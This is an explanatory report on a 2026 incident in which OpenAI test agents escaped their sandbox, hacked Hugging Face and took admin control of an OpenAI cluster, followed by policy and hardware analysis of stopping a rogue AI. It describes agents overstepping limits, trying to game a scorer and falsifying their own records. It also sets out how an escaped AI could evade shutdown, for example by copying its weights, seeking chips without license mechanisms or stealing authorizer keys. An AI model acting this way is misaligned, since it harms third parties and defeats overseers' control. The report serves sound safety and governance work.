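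OpenAI let three researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, study the agents' records on its premises for six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, attributes roughly 5 percent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI was already selling.

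The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. They had already worked out the answers, but they expected the scorer to reject any answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for cheating, so the attack gained them nothing. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and took a limited amount of internal data. They also used a cloud customer's machine and a stranger's account on another service as staging posts. Some agents that found the message board refused to take part.

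The models ran in OpenAI's research environment. The agents sent commands to Hugging Face's servers, but OpenAI's summary does not describe any agent copying a model's weights out of that environment. OpenAI could therefore stop every agent by stopping the models on machines it controlled.

### How OpenAI noticed and stopped them

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves the first message for other agents |
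| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using the message board and reaching the internet |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide that the test need not stop |
| July 5–7 | After an outage, OpenAI rebuilds the service the agents had misused and resumes testing |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
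| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses a break-in |
| July 19 | An alert on OpenAI's own network leads staff to stop the ExploitGym runs |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model and models derived from it |
| July 29 | OpenAI shuts down one more version from the same family |

OpenAI stopped the tests eight days after the first intrusion at Hugging Face and 22 days after an earlier alert, which its staff had decided did not require stopping them. The final alert came from the agents' activity on OpenAI's own network, where they had gained administrator control of a research cluster. On July 17, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

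The attack on Hugging Face had mostly ended before anyone at OpenAI knew about it. Many of the agents' runs stopped early on July 12, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why. The shutdown on July 19 ended a later attack, on OpenAI itself.

Stopping the known test was quick, but the cleanup took longer. In the first hours of July 20, staff removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 software repositories they had used for messages, according to OpenAI's technical report. The company also blocked ExploitGym from running and cut the sandboxes off from the internet. By July 23, it believed it had shut down the whole family of research models, but it found the last version six days later. Stopping one model also did not undo what its agents had left behind. On July 19, agents running a different model found a key that earlier agents had stolen and used it to regain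 administrator access.

Only OpenAI has described how it detected and stopped the agents. Its agreement with METR and Redwood Research left the company's response out of the investigation. The agents were trying to pass a test, and Greenblatt writes that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how hard it would be to stop an AI that was trying to avoid shutdown.

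### The bill

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23. A press release from Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), gave two recent reasons for the bill. The first was the Hugging Face incident, which it attributed to GPT-5.6 Sol. The second was that the Commerce Department had "awkwardly" used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking abilities.

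The bill's text is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, so Lieu's office probably drafted it with other cases in mind. If both chambers don't pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to a company that meets three conditions:

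- It operates an AI system whose development used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices.
- It offers the system to others, for example as an online service.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

At $2.50 to $4 an hour for an H100, $100 million buys 25 to 40 million chip-hours. At the chip's rated speed on 16-bit numbers, that is roughly 10²⁶ operations, about the reporting threshold in the revoked executive order. Unlike that threshold, a fixed dollar amount allows more computation as prices fall. The Department of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that.

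Homeland Security, acting through the head of its cybersecurity agency, would also have 90 days to write rules requiring these companies to be able to:

- stop the system's inference, meaning the computation that produces its output
- cut off users' access to it
- suspend accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or the department considers risky
- shut the system down

Lieu's office says the bill also requires the ability to throttle a system, but under the text the department only has to consider requiring this. The possible steps include slowing a system's output, reducing its computing power, disabling a capability, and moving work that depends on it to an older version. The department would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

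Throttling one model does not necessarily reduce how much AI computing a company does. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that OpenAI moved its new Astra model into more secure environments in August. In the following week, OpenAI cut the chips assigned to Astra-class models by 59.2 percent, but offset about 85 percent of that cut by assigning more chips to other models. An expiring license on the chips would restrict every model that ran on them.

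### What would trigger an order

Homeland Security could order a company to act once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. It would first have to consult the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence. Any of four events would count, if they happened outside "red-teaming or other structured testing":

1. The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
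2. The system does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
3. The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario. The examples include changing its own safety restrictions and getting unauthorized access to its own weights.

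The fourth trigger is very broad. A coding assistant that deleted a failing test instead of fixing the program would arguably be pursuing an unintended goal. The department could hardly shut down a whole product over that, because its order would have to be proportionate, but the definition still leaves officials a lot of discretion.

The department could issue an order only after finding that an incident had already happened, although under the fourth trigger that incident could be an attempt that did no damage. This power is narrower than some of the bill's supporters suggest. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the bill would let the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm", but the text mentions credible risk only in describing the steps that companies might have to be ready to take.

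It is doubtful whether the bill would have covered the July incident, because ExploitGym was structured testing, which the definition excludes. A government lawyer could reply that the test ended at the edge of the sandbox, so an attack on another company's servers was not part of it. The bill does not define structured testing, but it defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which would help the government's case.

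The model that caused most of the damage was also not on sale. OpenAI would probably fall under the bill because of its public products, but the bill is unclear on whether the abilities it requires would extend to models used only for research. That gap is significant because, by OpenAI's account, the company had not applied the safeguards on its public products to all of its internal tests.

### Orders, appeals and fines

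If the department ordered a company to shut down a system, the company would have to do so as soon as practicable, tell users as far as it could, and confirm to the department that it had complied. It would also have to preserve the model's weights and the records of its activity. The department would then check compliance, for example by audit or on-site inspection, and report to Congress.

The company would have until March 3 to ask the department to reconsider. The department would then have five days to reply, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have until April 30 to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The request to the department would not suspend the order, so a mistaken order could cause a company to lose its product for a week even if officials corrected the mistake.

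A company could be fined up to $2 million a day for violating the rules, or up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order. A company that just met the bill's revenue threshold would earn about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the larger fine would be about 15 times its daily revenue. A company with $20 billion a year in revenue would take in about $55 million a day and could afford to keep paying the fine while it fought the order. The department could also ask the Attorney General to sue.

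The law would rely heavily on companies to report promptly, giving them 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. In July, OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public within two days of the alert, but it had taken much longer to realize there was anything to report. The bill's 15-day period would have started only once OpenAI realized this.

### Control Room

OpenAI has since built a central system to stop its research models faster. The system tracks model workloads across the company's research machines and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026.

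凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how this works. Other AI models monitor the reasoning and actions of the model under test. Depending on how serious a problem is, they can raise an alert or pause the job themselves. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room. The next time the job requests output, the inference engine, the program that runs the model, checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it does not. The delay of up to 35 seconds, which OpenAI is working to shorten, comes from a cache that briefly stores recent permissions.

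If Control Room fails, or if someone turns it off or tampers with it, the engine refuses all requests until Control Room is working again. This resembles Petrie's deadman's switch for chips. The rule covers all of OpenAI's frontier research, and the company is extending it to its other research. An outage would stop many experiments, but a company can accept that more easily in its own research than in a product other people depend on. OpenAI handles its public services separately and says it can already take those models offline.

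Even the ability to stop a test instantly would not have helped on June 27, because the people who saw the alert decided to let the test continue. OpenAI has therefore changed its rules. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also building a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

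These agents can still do a lot in half an hour. On July 11 they first extracted confidential data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38, and by 05:04, 26 minutes later, they had shared working credentials with one another. Under the new rule, staff who received a severe alert at 04:38 could have taken until 05:08 to pause the agents.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because the company improved its monitors' detection of this kind of behavior after studying the incident. The agents had also been looking for ways to falsify their records. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications, apparently made as trials, in about 7 percent of the records they evaluated. A monitor that reads only the records could miss what an agent hid by falsifying them.

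### Where a company's control ends

Control Room works because OpenAI's engine checks for permission before it runs a model. If somebody copied the model's weights to another company's server, a different engine would run them without that check. An order under the AI Kill Switch Act would have the same limit, since OpenAI could obey it completely without affecting the copy.

The bill treats an AI's unauthorized access to its own weights as grounds for an order, but the order could come too late. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy in about 13 minutes. The company would have 15 days to report the incident, so the government would be unlikely to hear about it in time, and the company's own monitors would have to stop the copying.

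A company can shut down a model that it runs on rented machines. If an AI took over the company's control software, the cloud supplier could still cut off the machines. The bill does not seem to require a supplier that only rents out chips to do this, because that supplier does not offer the AI system. A cloud company that sold access to a covered model, and earned enough from it, might also have to meet the bill's requirements.

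Most open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, would also remain out of reach. A developer can shut down its own online version of such a model, but not the copies on other people's computers. The bill would make Homeland Security consider how developers release their weights when it updated its definitions, but even if that brought more of these developers under the law, they still couldn't stop the downloaded copies. The bill also exempts anyone who runs a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial purposes.

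## What each mechanism would do against a rogue AI

A developer cannot shut down a copy of its AI that is running on someone else's computer. A mechanism in the chip might still stop the copy, depending on how the AI got its chips, how many it needs, and whether those chips have the mechanism.

### How many chips it would need

To run a model, a group of chips needs enough memory to hold the model's weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone require at least 13 H100s, and the model needs some additional memory for the text it is working on. Two standard servers with eight H100s each have 1,280 gigabytes in total, which would probably be enough. Renting both for a year at $2.50 to $4 an hour per chip would cost $350,000 to $560,000.

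*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, sets its limit at almost exactly this size, covering any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s. The treaty would cover three eight-chip servers in one building but not two, so an AI with a trillion weights could run just under the limit.

Frontier AI research takes far more chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million two years later, including the chips that served customers. Epoch AI adds that a company with the equivalent of a million H100s could run dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once, which implies roughly 20,000 to 40,000 for each. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models take more computation to train.

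An AI that was only adapting itself could use fewer chips. Ansari cites an estimate that fine-tuning, which means further training of a finished model, usually takes under 1 percent of the original computation. If the original run used 30,000 chips, fine-tuning over the same length of time would need at most 300.

Training also takes fewer chips over time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by about two-thirds each year. A model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,100 in 2024, and at the same rate would take about 120 in 2026. The chips might not have to be in one place. Ansari cites startups that have trained models of up to 10 billion weights over ordinary internet connections. In one project, INTELLECT-1, the machines exchanged results only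 once every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether this method can keep up with frontier training.

Better methods help everyone, so an AI with 120 chips would still trail companies that had a million and used the same methods. It would also be much harder to find, because it would use much less electricity. An H100 draws 700 watts, and a data center uses about twice as much power as its chips, so 16 H100s need about 22 kilowatts, as much as 18 average American homes. A data center with 100,000 H100s needs 140 megawatts, as much as 110,000 homes, and its electricity company would certainly know about it.

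### The developer's machines

While a rogue AI runs on its developer's machines, the developer can stop it with software, as OpenAI stopped its agents in July 2026. If the developer rents the machines, the cloud company can also cut off access to them. Ansari rates this kind of access control as deployable now and notes that cloud companies already use it widely.

An outside authorizer would matter if the developer could not or would not act. The AI might have taken over the company's control software, or managers might think the AI too profitable to stop. The authorizer could refuse to renew the licenses for the whole site, which would also halt the company's other work there. But the authorizer would first have to hear about the problem, probably from the developer. In June 2026, OpenAI staff saw an alert and decided to let the test go on. An authorizer that relied on their judgment would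 have renewed the licenses.

A location check would add nothing here, and remote attestation would reveal replaced firmware but not a permitted program that was misbehaving.

A sealed module could help most, by encrypting the weights so that the AI could not run a copy elsewhere. People could then still stop it by switching off the machines it was on. This capability is a long way off. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives models that run only on particular hardware its lowest grade for readiness, meaning that not even a working prototype exists.

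### Hijacked machines

The owner of a hijacked machine can unplug it but may not know it has been hijacked. Barnett and colleagues suggest finding a rogue AI through its internet addresses, or by using software that recognizes AI-written text. In their optimistic case, it has reached only a few data centers, which people can find and shut down. In their pessimistic case, many copies are running on personal computers, and tracking them down may be "effectively impossible".

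Expiring licenses would do little against a rogue AI running on chips it has broken into. Suppose a university owns 16 H100s with weekly licenses, and an AI breaks in and runs on them at night. The authorizer keeps renewing the licenses because the university is an honest customer. It stops only if somebody reports the break-in, and by then the university can shut the chips down itself. The licenses would help only if the authorizer refused to renew them for a large group of chips at once, without knowing which ones the AI was using.

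Location checks and attestation would show nothing wrong with the university's chips. A sealed module could refuse altered or encrypted models, but it would load an unaltered copy of an approved one.

The AI might also avoid AI chips. In 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* noted that a laptop could already run small models, but not frontier ones. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* predicts that smaller, cheaper models will quickly match today's best. None of the main mechanisms would cover a laptop or a gaming card, and Barnett and colleagues put controls on consumer computers in their lowest grade.

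### Rented chips

A cloud company can suspend an account at any time if it knows which one to suspend. Identity checks on customers would make the right account easier to find, and Ansari expects them to be ready soon. But a customer refused by one company can go to another, or divide the work among several.

Ansari also describes a proposal for cloud companies to count each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total nears a legal threshold. This is a sensible way to catch a large training run, but it would miss an AI that rented 16 H100s for a year. That AI would use about 140,000 chip-hours, half a percent of what it takes to perform 10²⁶ operations at the chip's rated speed.

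Barnett and colleagues propose checking that customers are human, both at cloud companies and on the financial and freelance-work websites where an AI might earn money to rent computing power. These checks would require no changes to chips, but they would not stop an AI with a human helper who passed them.

A usage license belongs to the company that owns the chips, so the authorizer would not normally see who was renting them. The authorizer could refuse to renew the license unless the company properly checked its customers' identities, and this might be the license's main use on rented chips. A government can already give orders to cloud companies on its own territory. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Licenses would give an American authorizer some power over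 the other 18 percent, where a careless cloud company might ignore a request from the US government but would lose the use of its chips if its license was not renewed.

### Chips bought through people

Chip mechanisms would add the most when people buy chips on a rogue AI's behalf, because whoever controls the power supply is then on the AI's side. The police could raid the building or have the electricity cut off, but only if they knew the address.

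A location check would flag chips that somebody had moved or disconnected. A license would do more, because the AI's helpers would have to keep asking for renewals, and each request would give the authorizer a chance to demand an inspection. If the authorizer refused to renew, the chips would stop working wherever they were. But a front company that kept its chips at the declared address and answered questions convincingly might pass every check for years.

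The helpers could also attack the chips. Ansari divides likely attackers into three groups. Businesses avoiding fees would mostly use software tricks. Well-funded groups outside government could physically attack selected chips with equipment that anyone can buy. States could use specialized laboratories. An AI with a few skilled helpers and a dozen chips would probably belong in the second group, and a dozen chips is few enough to attack physically.

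For attackers in the first two groups, Ansari thinks it is enough that breaking the protection costs more than obeying the rules. For states, he wants tampering to leave evidence that inspectors can find later. Neither standard fits a rogue AI well, because it cannot obey a rule that says it must stop and is not bound by a treaty it could be caught violating. A seal that wipes the chip's keys would therefore be much more useful against it than one that records the break-in.

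### The four routes compared

In the table, E marks a step that somebody has carried out, even if only on a small scale or for another purpose. A marks a step that rests on an argument about how a design should work.

| How the AI got its chips | Who can stop it now | Location check | Remote attestation | Expiring license or off-switch | Sealed module |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed on its developer's machines | Developer or cloud company (E) | No help, since the chips have not moved (A) | Shows replaced firmware (E), not misuse (A) | Lets an outsider halt the site if the developer does not (A) | Could keep a copy from running elsewhere (A) |
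| Hijacked them | Owner, after noticing (E) | No help (A) | Little help, since the AI need not change the firmware (A) | Renews as usual unless someone reports the break-in (A) | Could refuse unapproved or encrypted models (A) |
| Rented them | Cloud company, by suspending the account (E) | No help (A) | Little help, and could assure the AI of privacy (A) | Puts pressure on careless cloud companies (A) | Could refuse unapproved or encrypted models (A) |
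| Bought them through people | Police, after finding the building (E) | Flags chips that move or go silent (E in small trials) | Shows whether the holder installed required firmware (E) | Stops the chips if the authorizer refuses renewal (A) | Same, and harder to tamper with (A) |

Nobody has yet used any of these mechanisms against an AI that was trying to avoid shutdown, so even the entries marked E are based on results against easier opponents.

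### The chips without a mechanism

Suppose that from some date every new AI chip has a working license mechanism, and that the world's total computing power multiplies by g each year. If the total is 1 at the start, it is gᵗ after t years. The old chips still contribute 1, so their share is 1/gᵗ, and the share of computing power with the mechanism is

1 − 1/gᵗ.

The formula ignores retirements. Epoch AI also ignores them in its estimates, reasoning that AI chips last several years and new sales are so large that retirements make little difference to the total.

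Epoch AI's *Data Insights* most recently put g, the factor by which computing capacity grows each year, at 2.6 on November 18, 2026. Three weeks earlier, Epoch AI had found that the computing power of chips sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, which gives nearly the same result. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant, so the table also includes a case where the total only doubles each year.

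The last column starts from the 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025. Multiplying by 2.6 gives about 52 million at the end of 2026. The table assumes that every chip sold from January 2027 has the mechanism, which is much sooner than anyone could manage.

| Years from the start | Share with the mechanism, g = 2.6 | Share with the mechanism, g = 2 | H100 equivalents without it |
|---|---|---|---|
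| 0 | 0% | 0% | 52 million |
| 1 | 62% | 50% | 52 million |
| 2 | 85% | 75% | 52 million |
| 3 | 94% | 88% | 52 million |
| 4 | 98% | 94% | 52 million |

The percentages are encouraging for a government that wants to limit frontier training, which needs a large share of the newest chips. Newer chips are also better at running AI agents than their rated speed suggests. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in a year. If that growth continued, the old chips would make up about 5 percent of the total after two years.

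The last column, which does not change, is the one that matters for an AI that needs 16 H100s. Fifty-two million H100 equivalents would make more than three million groups of 16, and that number would fall only as chips wore out or owners replaced them. If a quarter of the remaining chips went out of use each year, nearly 3 million would be left after ten years, enough for about 180,000 groups.

Starting later makes this worse. If the mechanism first appeared in January 2029, the share would rise exactly as in the table, but about 350 million H100 equivalents would lack it instead of 52 million. Partial adoption is worse still. Nvidia's chips account for over 60 percent of the total, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip production*. If only Nvidia adopted the mechanism and its share stayed at 60 percent, the computing power without the mechanism would more than triple in two years, to about 170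 million H100 equivalents.

Old chips matter more if the AI can copy itself. Suppose it copies itself to machines at random three years after the start, when 94 percent of computing power has the mechanism, and the authorizer then refuses all renewals. A single copy would have a 6 percent chance of being on old chips and surviving. The chance of at least one copy surviving would be about 50 percent with 12 copies and over 99 percent with 100. An AI that deliberately looked for old chips would need only one copy.

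### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari grades 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have a production system or working prototype. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no basic research. Those graded "requires R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts. Several mechanisms get different grades for different versions. Ansari grades the mechanisms most relevant to a rogue AI as follows.

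| Ansari's rating | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Suspending cloud accounts, inspecting sites, export controls, spotting large clusters by their power use |
| Near-term | Location checks in software, chip registries, identity checks on cloud customers, attestation on commercial hardware |
| Requires R&D | Hardware off-switches, remote disabling, licenses enforced in hardware, on-chip meters, sealed modules, attestation that withstands a hostile state |
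| Speculative | Shared cryptographic control of training runs, limits on networking built into chips |

Ansari adds that remote disabling is politically speculative even if engineers can build it, because importing countries would object to depending on chip-making countries in this way. Chinese buyers' distrust of Nvidia's H20 in 2025 is consistent with this.

Barnett and colleagues give their lowest grade to every kind of hardware-enabled mechanism, including location tracking, while Ansari calls software location checks near-term. Engineers have run a timing-based location check on H100s, and Nvidia reportedly uses one on more than 100,000 chips, so Ansari's rating looks closer to where the technology stands now. Barnett and colleagues give their top grade to controls at data centers, such as on-site switches and resident inspectors. These controls have the major advantage of working on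 chips already sold.

Large data centers are also easier to count. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites that hold an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power. To stop a rogue AI from training a successor, a government could start by using a list like that to contact the sites' operators, but the list would be little use against an AI running on two servers in a rented office.

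Most of the mechanisms on Ansari's list are meant to monitor or limit training. He finds no comprehensive framework for governing the computation used to run finished models, which a rogue AI needs to keep running. He also cites a warning that lowering thresholds far enough to catch attacks by very small AI systems would disrupt a lot of ordinary business and academic work.

### Last resorts

If a rogue AI had spread to old chips around the world, governments would need more than licenses. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper, Vermeer (2025) examined three last-resort measures against an AI that threatened humanity or the survival of the US government. He looked for responses that the United States could carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect, and left out cutting power to particular data centers because it is too local.

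**Electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear warhead detonated in space would produce a pulse that induces high voltages in wires on the ground. At the peak field of 50,000 volts per meter, a one-centimeter antenna would pick up 500 volts, which could destroy small electronics. But a building with metal siding and no windows cuts the field to a tenth, and Vermeer thinks large computing facilities may have especially good shielding. Each warhead would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 warheads.

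The pulse would probably do more harm to the power grid, which both people and the AI need. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the detonations for the start of a nuclear war. Vermeer concludes that this may not be a viable option.

**Internet shutdown.** The internet has no central switch. Vermeer considers persuading or forcing the biggest network companies to withdraw the routes that carry traffic, but many of these companies are outside the United States. Another way is to shut down the 13 root servers of the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organizations, nine of them American, run these servers. Most lookups would fail after about a day, when stored copies expired, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

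Physically disconnecting the network would involve thousands of people at hundreds of sites, although disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Any of these measures would only contain the AI, and people would then have to find and remove it without the internet to coordinate the search.

**AI against AI.** One idea is "digital vermin", programs that would break into computers, copy themselves, change their own code to adapt, and use up processing power the rogue AI would otherwise use. Another is a hunter/killer AI that breaks into the same machines and removes the rogue AI. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but they are speculative. A hunter/killer AI independent enough to win might itself escape control, and restricting it to prevent that might make it lose. Its main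 advantage is that it could openly use whole data centers while the rogue AI scavenged for chips.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work, that governments should plan together before a crisis, and that preventing a crisis matters most. He lists hardware-based options as a topic for later research.

The authorizer could also refuse every license at once. This would be milder than a nuclear electromagnetic pulse, because it requires no missile and the authorizer could undo it by issuing new licenses. It would work well with an internet shutdown, which would keep the AI from copying itself while the licenses on the chips it was using expired one by one. The shutdown would also keep honest owners from renewing their licenses online, so hospitals and the people hunting the AI would need licenses delivered another way, such as on storage devices. Neither measure would stop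 old chips that don't need a license.

### The case for permission that runs out

The best argument for expiring licenses is that the authorizer does not have to know where the AI is. Every other way of stopping a chip requires an address, an account or a network connection. A chip that needs a license will stop when the license expires, even if the search for the AI takes months or never succeeds.

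Supporters can argue that this would help even if it did not destroy the AI. Suppose the AI is using 100,000 H100 equivalents, spread at random over the world's chips three years after the mechanism became universal. If the authorizer refuses all renewals, the AI keeps only the 6 percent that are too old to have the mechanism, or about 5,700. If each copy of the AI needs 16 H100 equivalents, the number of copies falls from 6,250 to about 360. The AI can then answer fewer messages, attack fewer networks and run fewer experiments. It also falls further behind the defenders' AI systems, so Vermeer's hunter would have a better chance against it.

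Delay is also useful if people use the time. An AI that has to spend a month looking for old chips is not spending that month on research, and software companies can meanwhile close the security holes it has been exploiting. Each attempt to rent, steal or buy more chips also gives people another chance to notice it.

Supporters can also point out that a company tempted to keep a dangerous but profitable model running might choose to shut it down, knowing that an outsider could use the mechanism to stop its chips.

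### The case against

A rogue AI could act before the licenses lapsed. Even with daily licenses, chips would keep running for half a day on average after a renewal was refused, in addition to the time it took someone to notice the problem. An AI that expected to be cut off would first copy itself to chips that nobody could stop, which might take only minutes, and begin its harmful work from there later.

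There would be plenty of those chips. The calculation that leaves 360 copies assumes the AI chooses chips at random, but an AI planning for its own survival could use remote attestation and product names to find old ones. It could also use chips from a country that had refused to adopt the mechanism. Ansari says the strongest skeptical position is that of the scholar Mueller, who holds that AI runs on ordinary distributed computing and that controlling AI would mean controlling all of that computing.

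The AI could also attack the licensing system by stealing or destroying the authorizer's key or by deceiving the signers. Destroying the key would leave the defenders worse off than if they had no such mechanism, because their own chips would stop working.

The last objection is that officials would be tempted to wait for more evidence before using the mechanism. Refusing all renewals would be a huge economic shock, and the evidence for doing it might be only a few strange log entries. The problem is worse for Vermeer's three options.

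### Which assumptions decide it

Supporters are right that licenses would constrain an AI that needs many chips. If an AI took over 100,000 new H100s to train a successor, all with weekly licenses, the chips would run for another three and a half days on average after renewal was refused. That is long enough for about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, less than a third of the 10²⁶ reporting threshold in the revoked US executive order. The AI could hardly replace a cluster of that size with scattered old chips, or hide one that used as much electricity as a city. This argument also assumes that somebody notices within days and that the AI cannot get at the key.

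Skeptics are right that a license would not stop an AI that is only trying to survive. Such an AI needs a few servers, and it could keep running on older chips that don't require a license even if the authorizer refused every renewal. Those chips will probably be available well into the 2030s, even if manufacturers start building in the requirement soon. The table of routes supports the same conclusion, since the license is most effective against chips that people have bought for the AI and least effective against chips it has hijacked from honest owners.

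In the intermediate case, the AI could survive on a few chips, so the value of reducing its scale depends on how much damage it can do while small. If it can cause a catastrophe from two servers, for example by stealing a weapon design or bringing down a power grid, reducing its scale would come too late. If it needs thousands of copies working for months, cutting it to a few hundred could be decisive, especially if the defenders still have their own chips.

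Licenses would be most useful against an AI skilled enough to escape from its developer but unable to obtain keys that several independent parties store offline. A less skilled AI would probably leave traces, and its developer or a cloud company could stop it without new hardware. A very capable one might steal the key. Authorizers could widen the range of AIs that licenses are most useful against by securing their keys better, but progress in AI hacking would narrow it.
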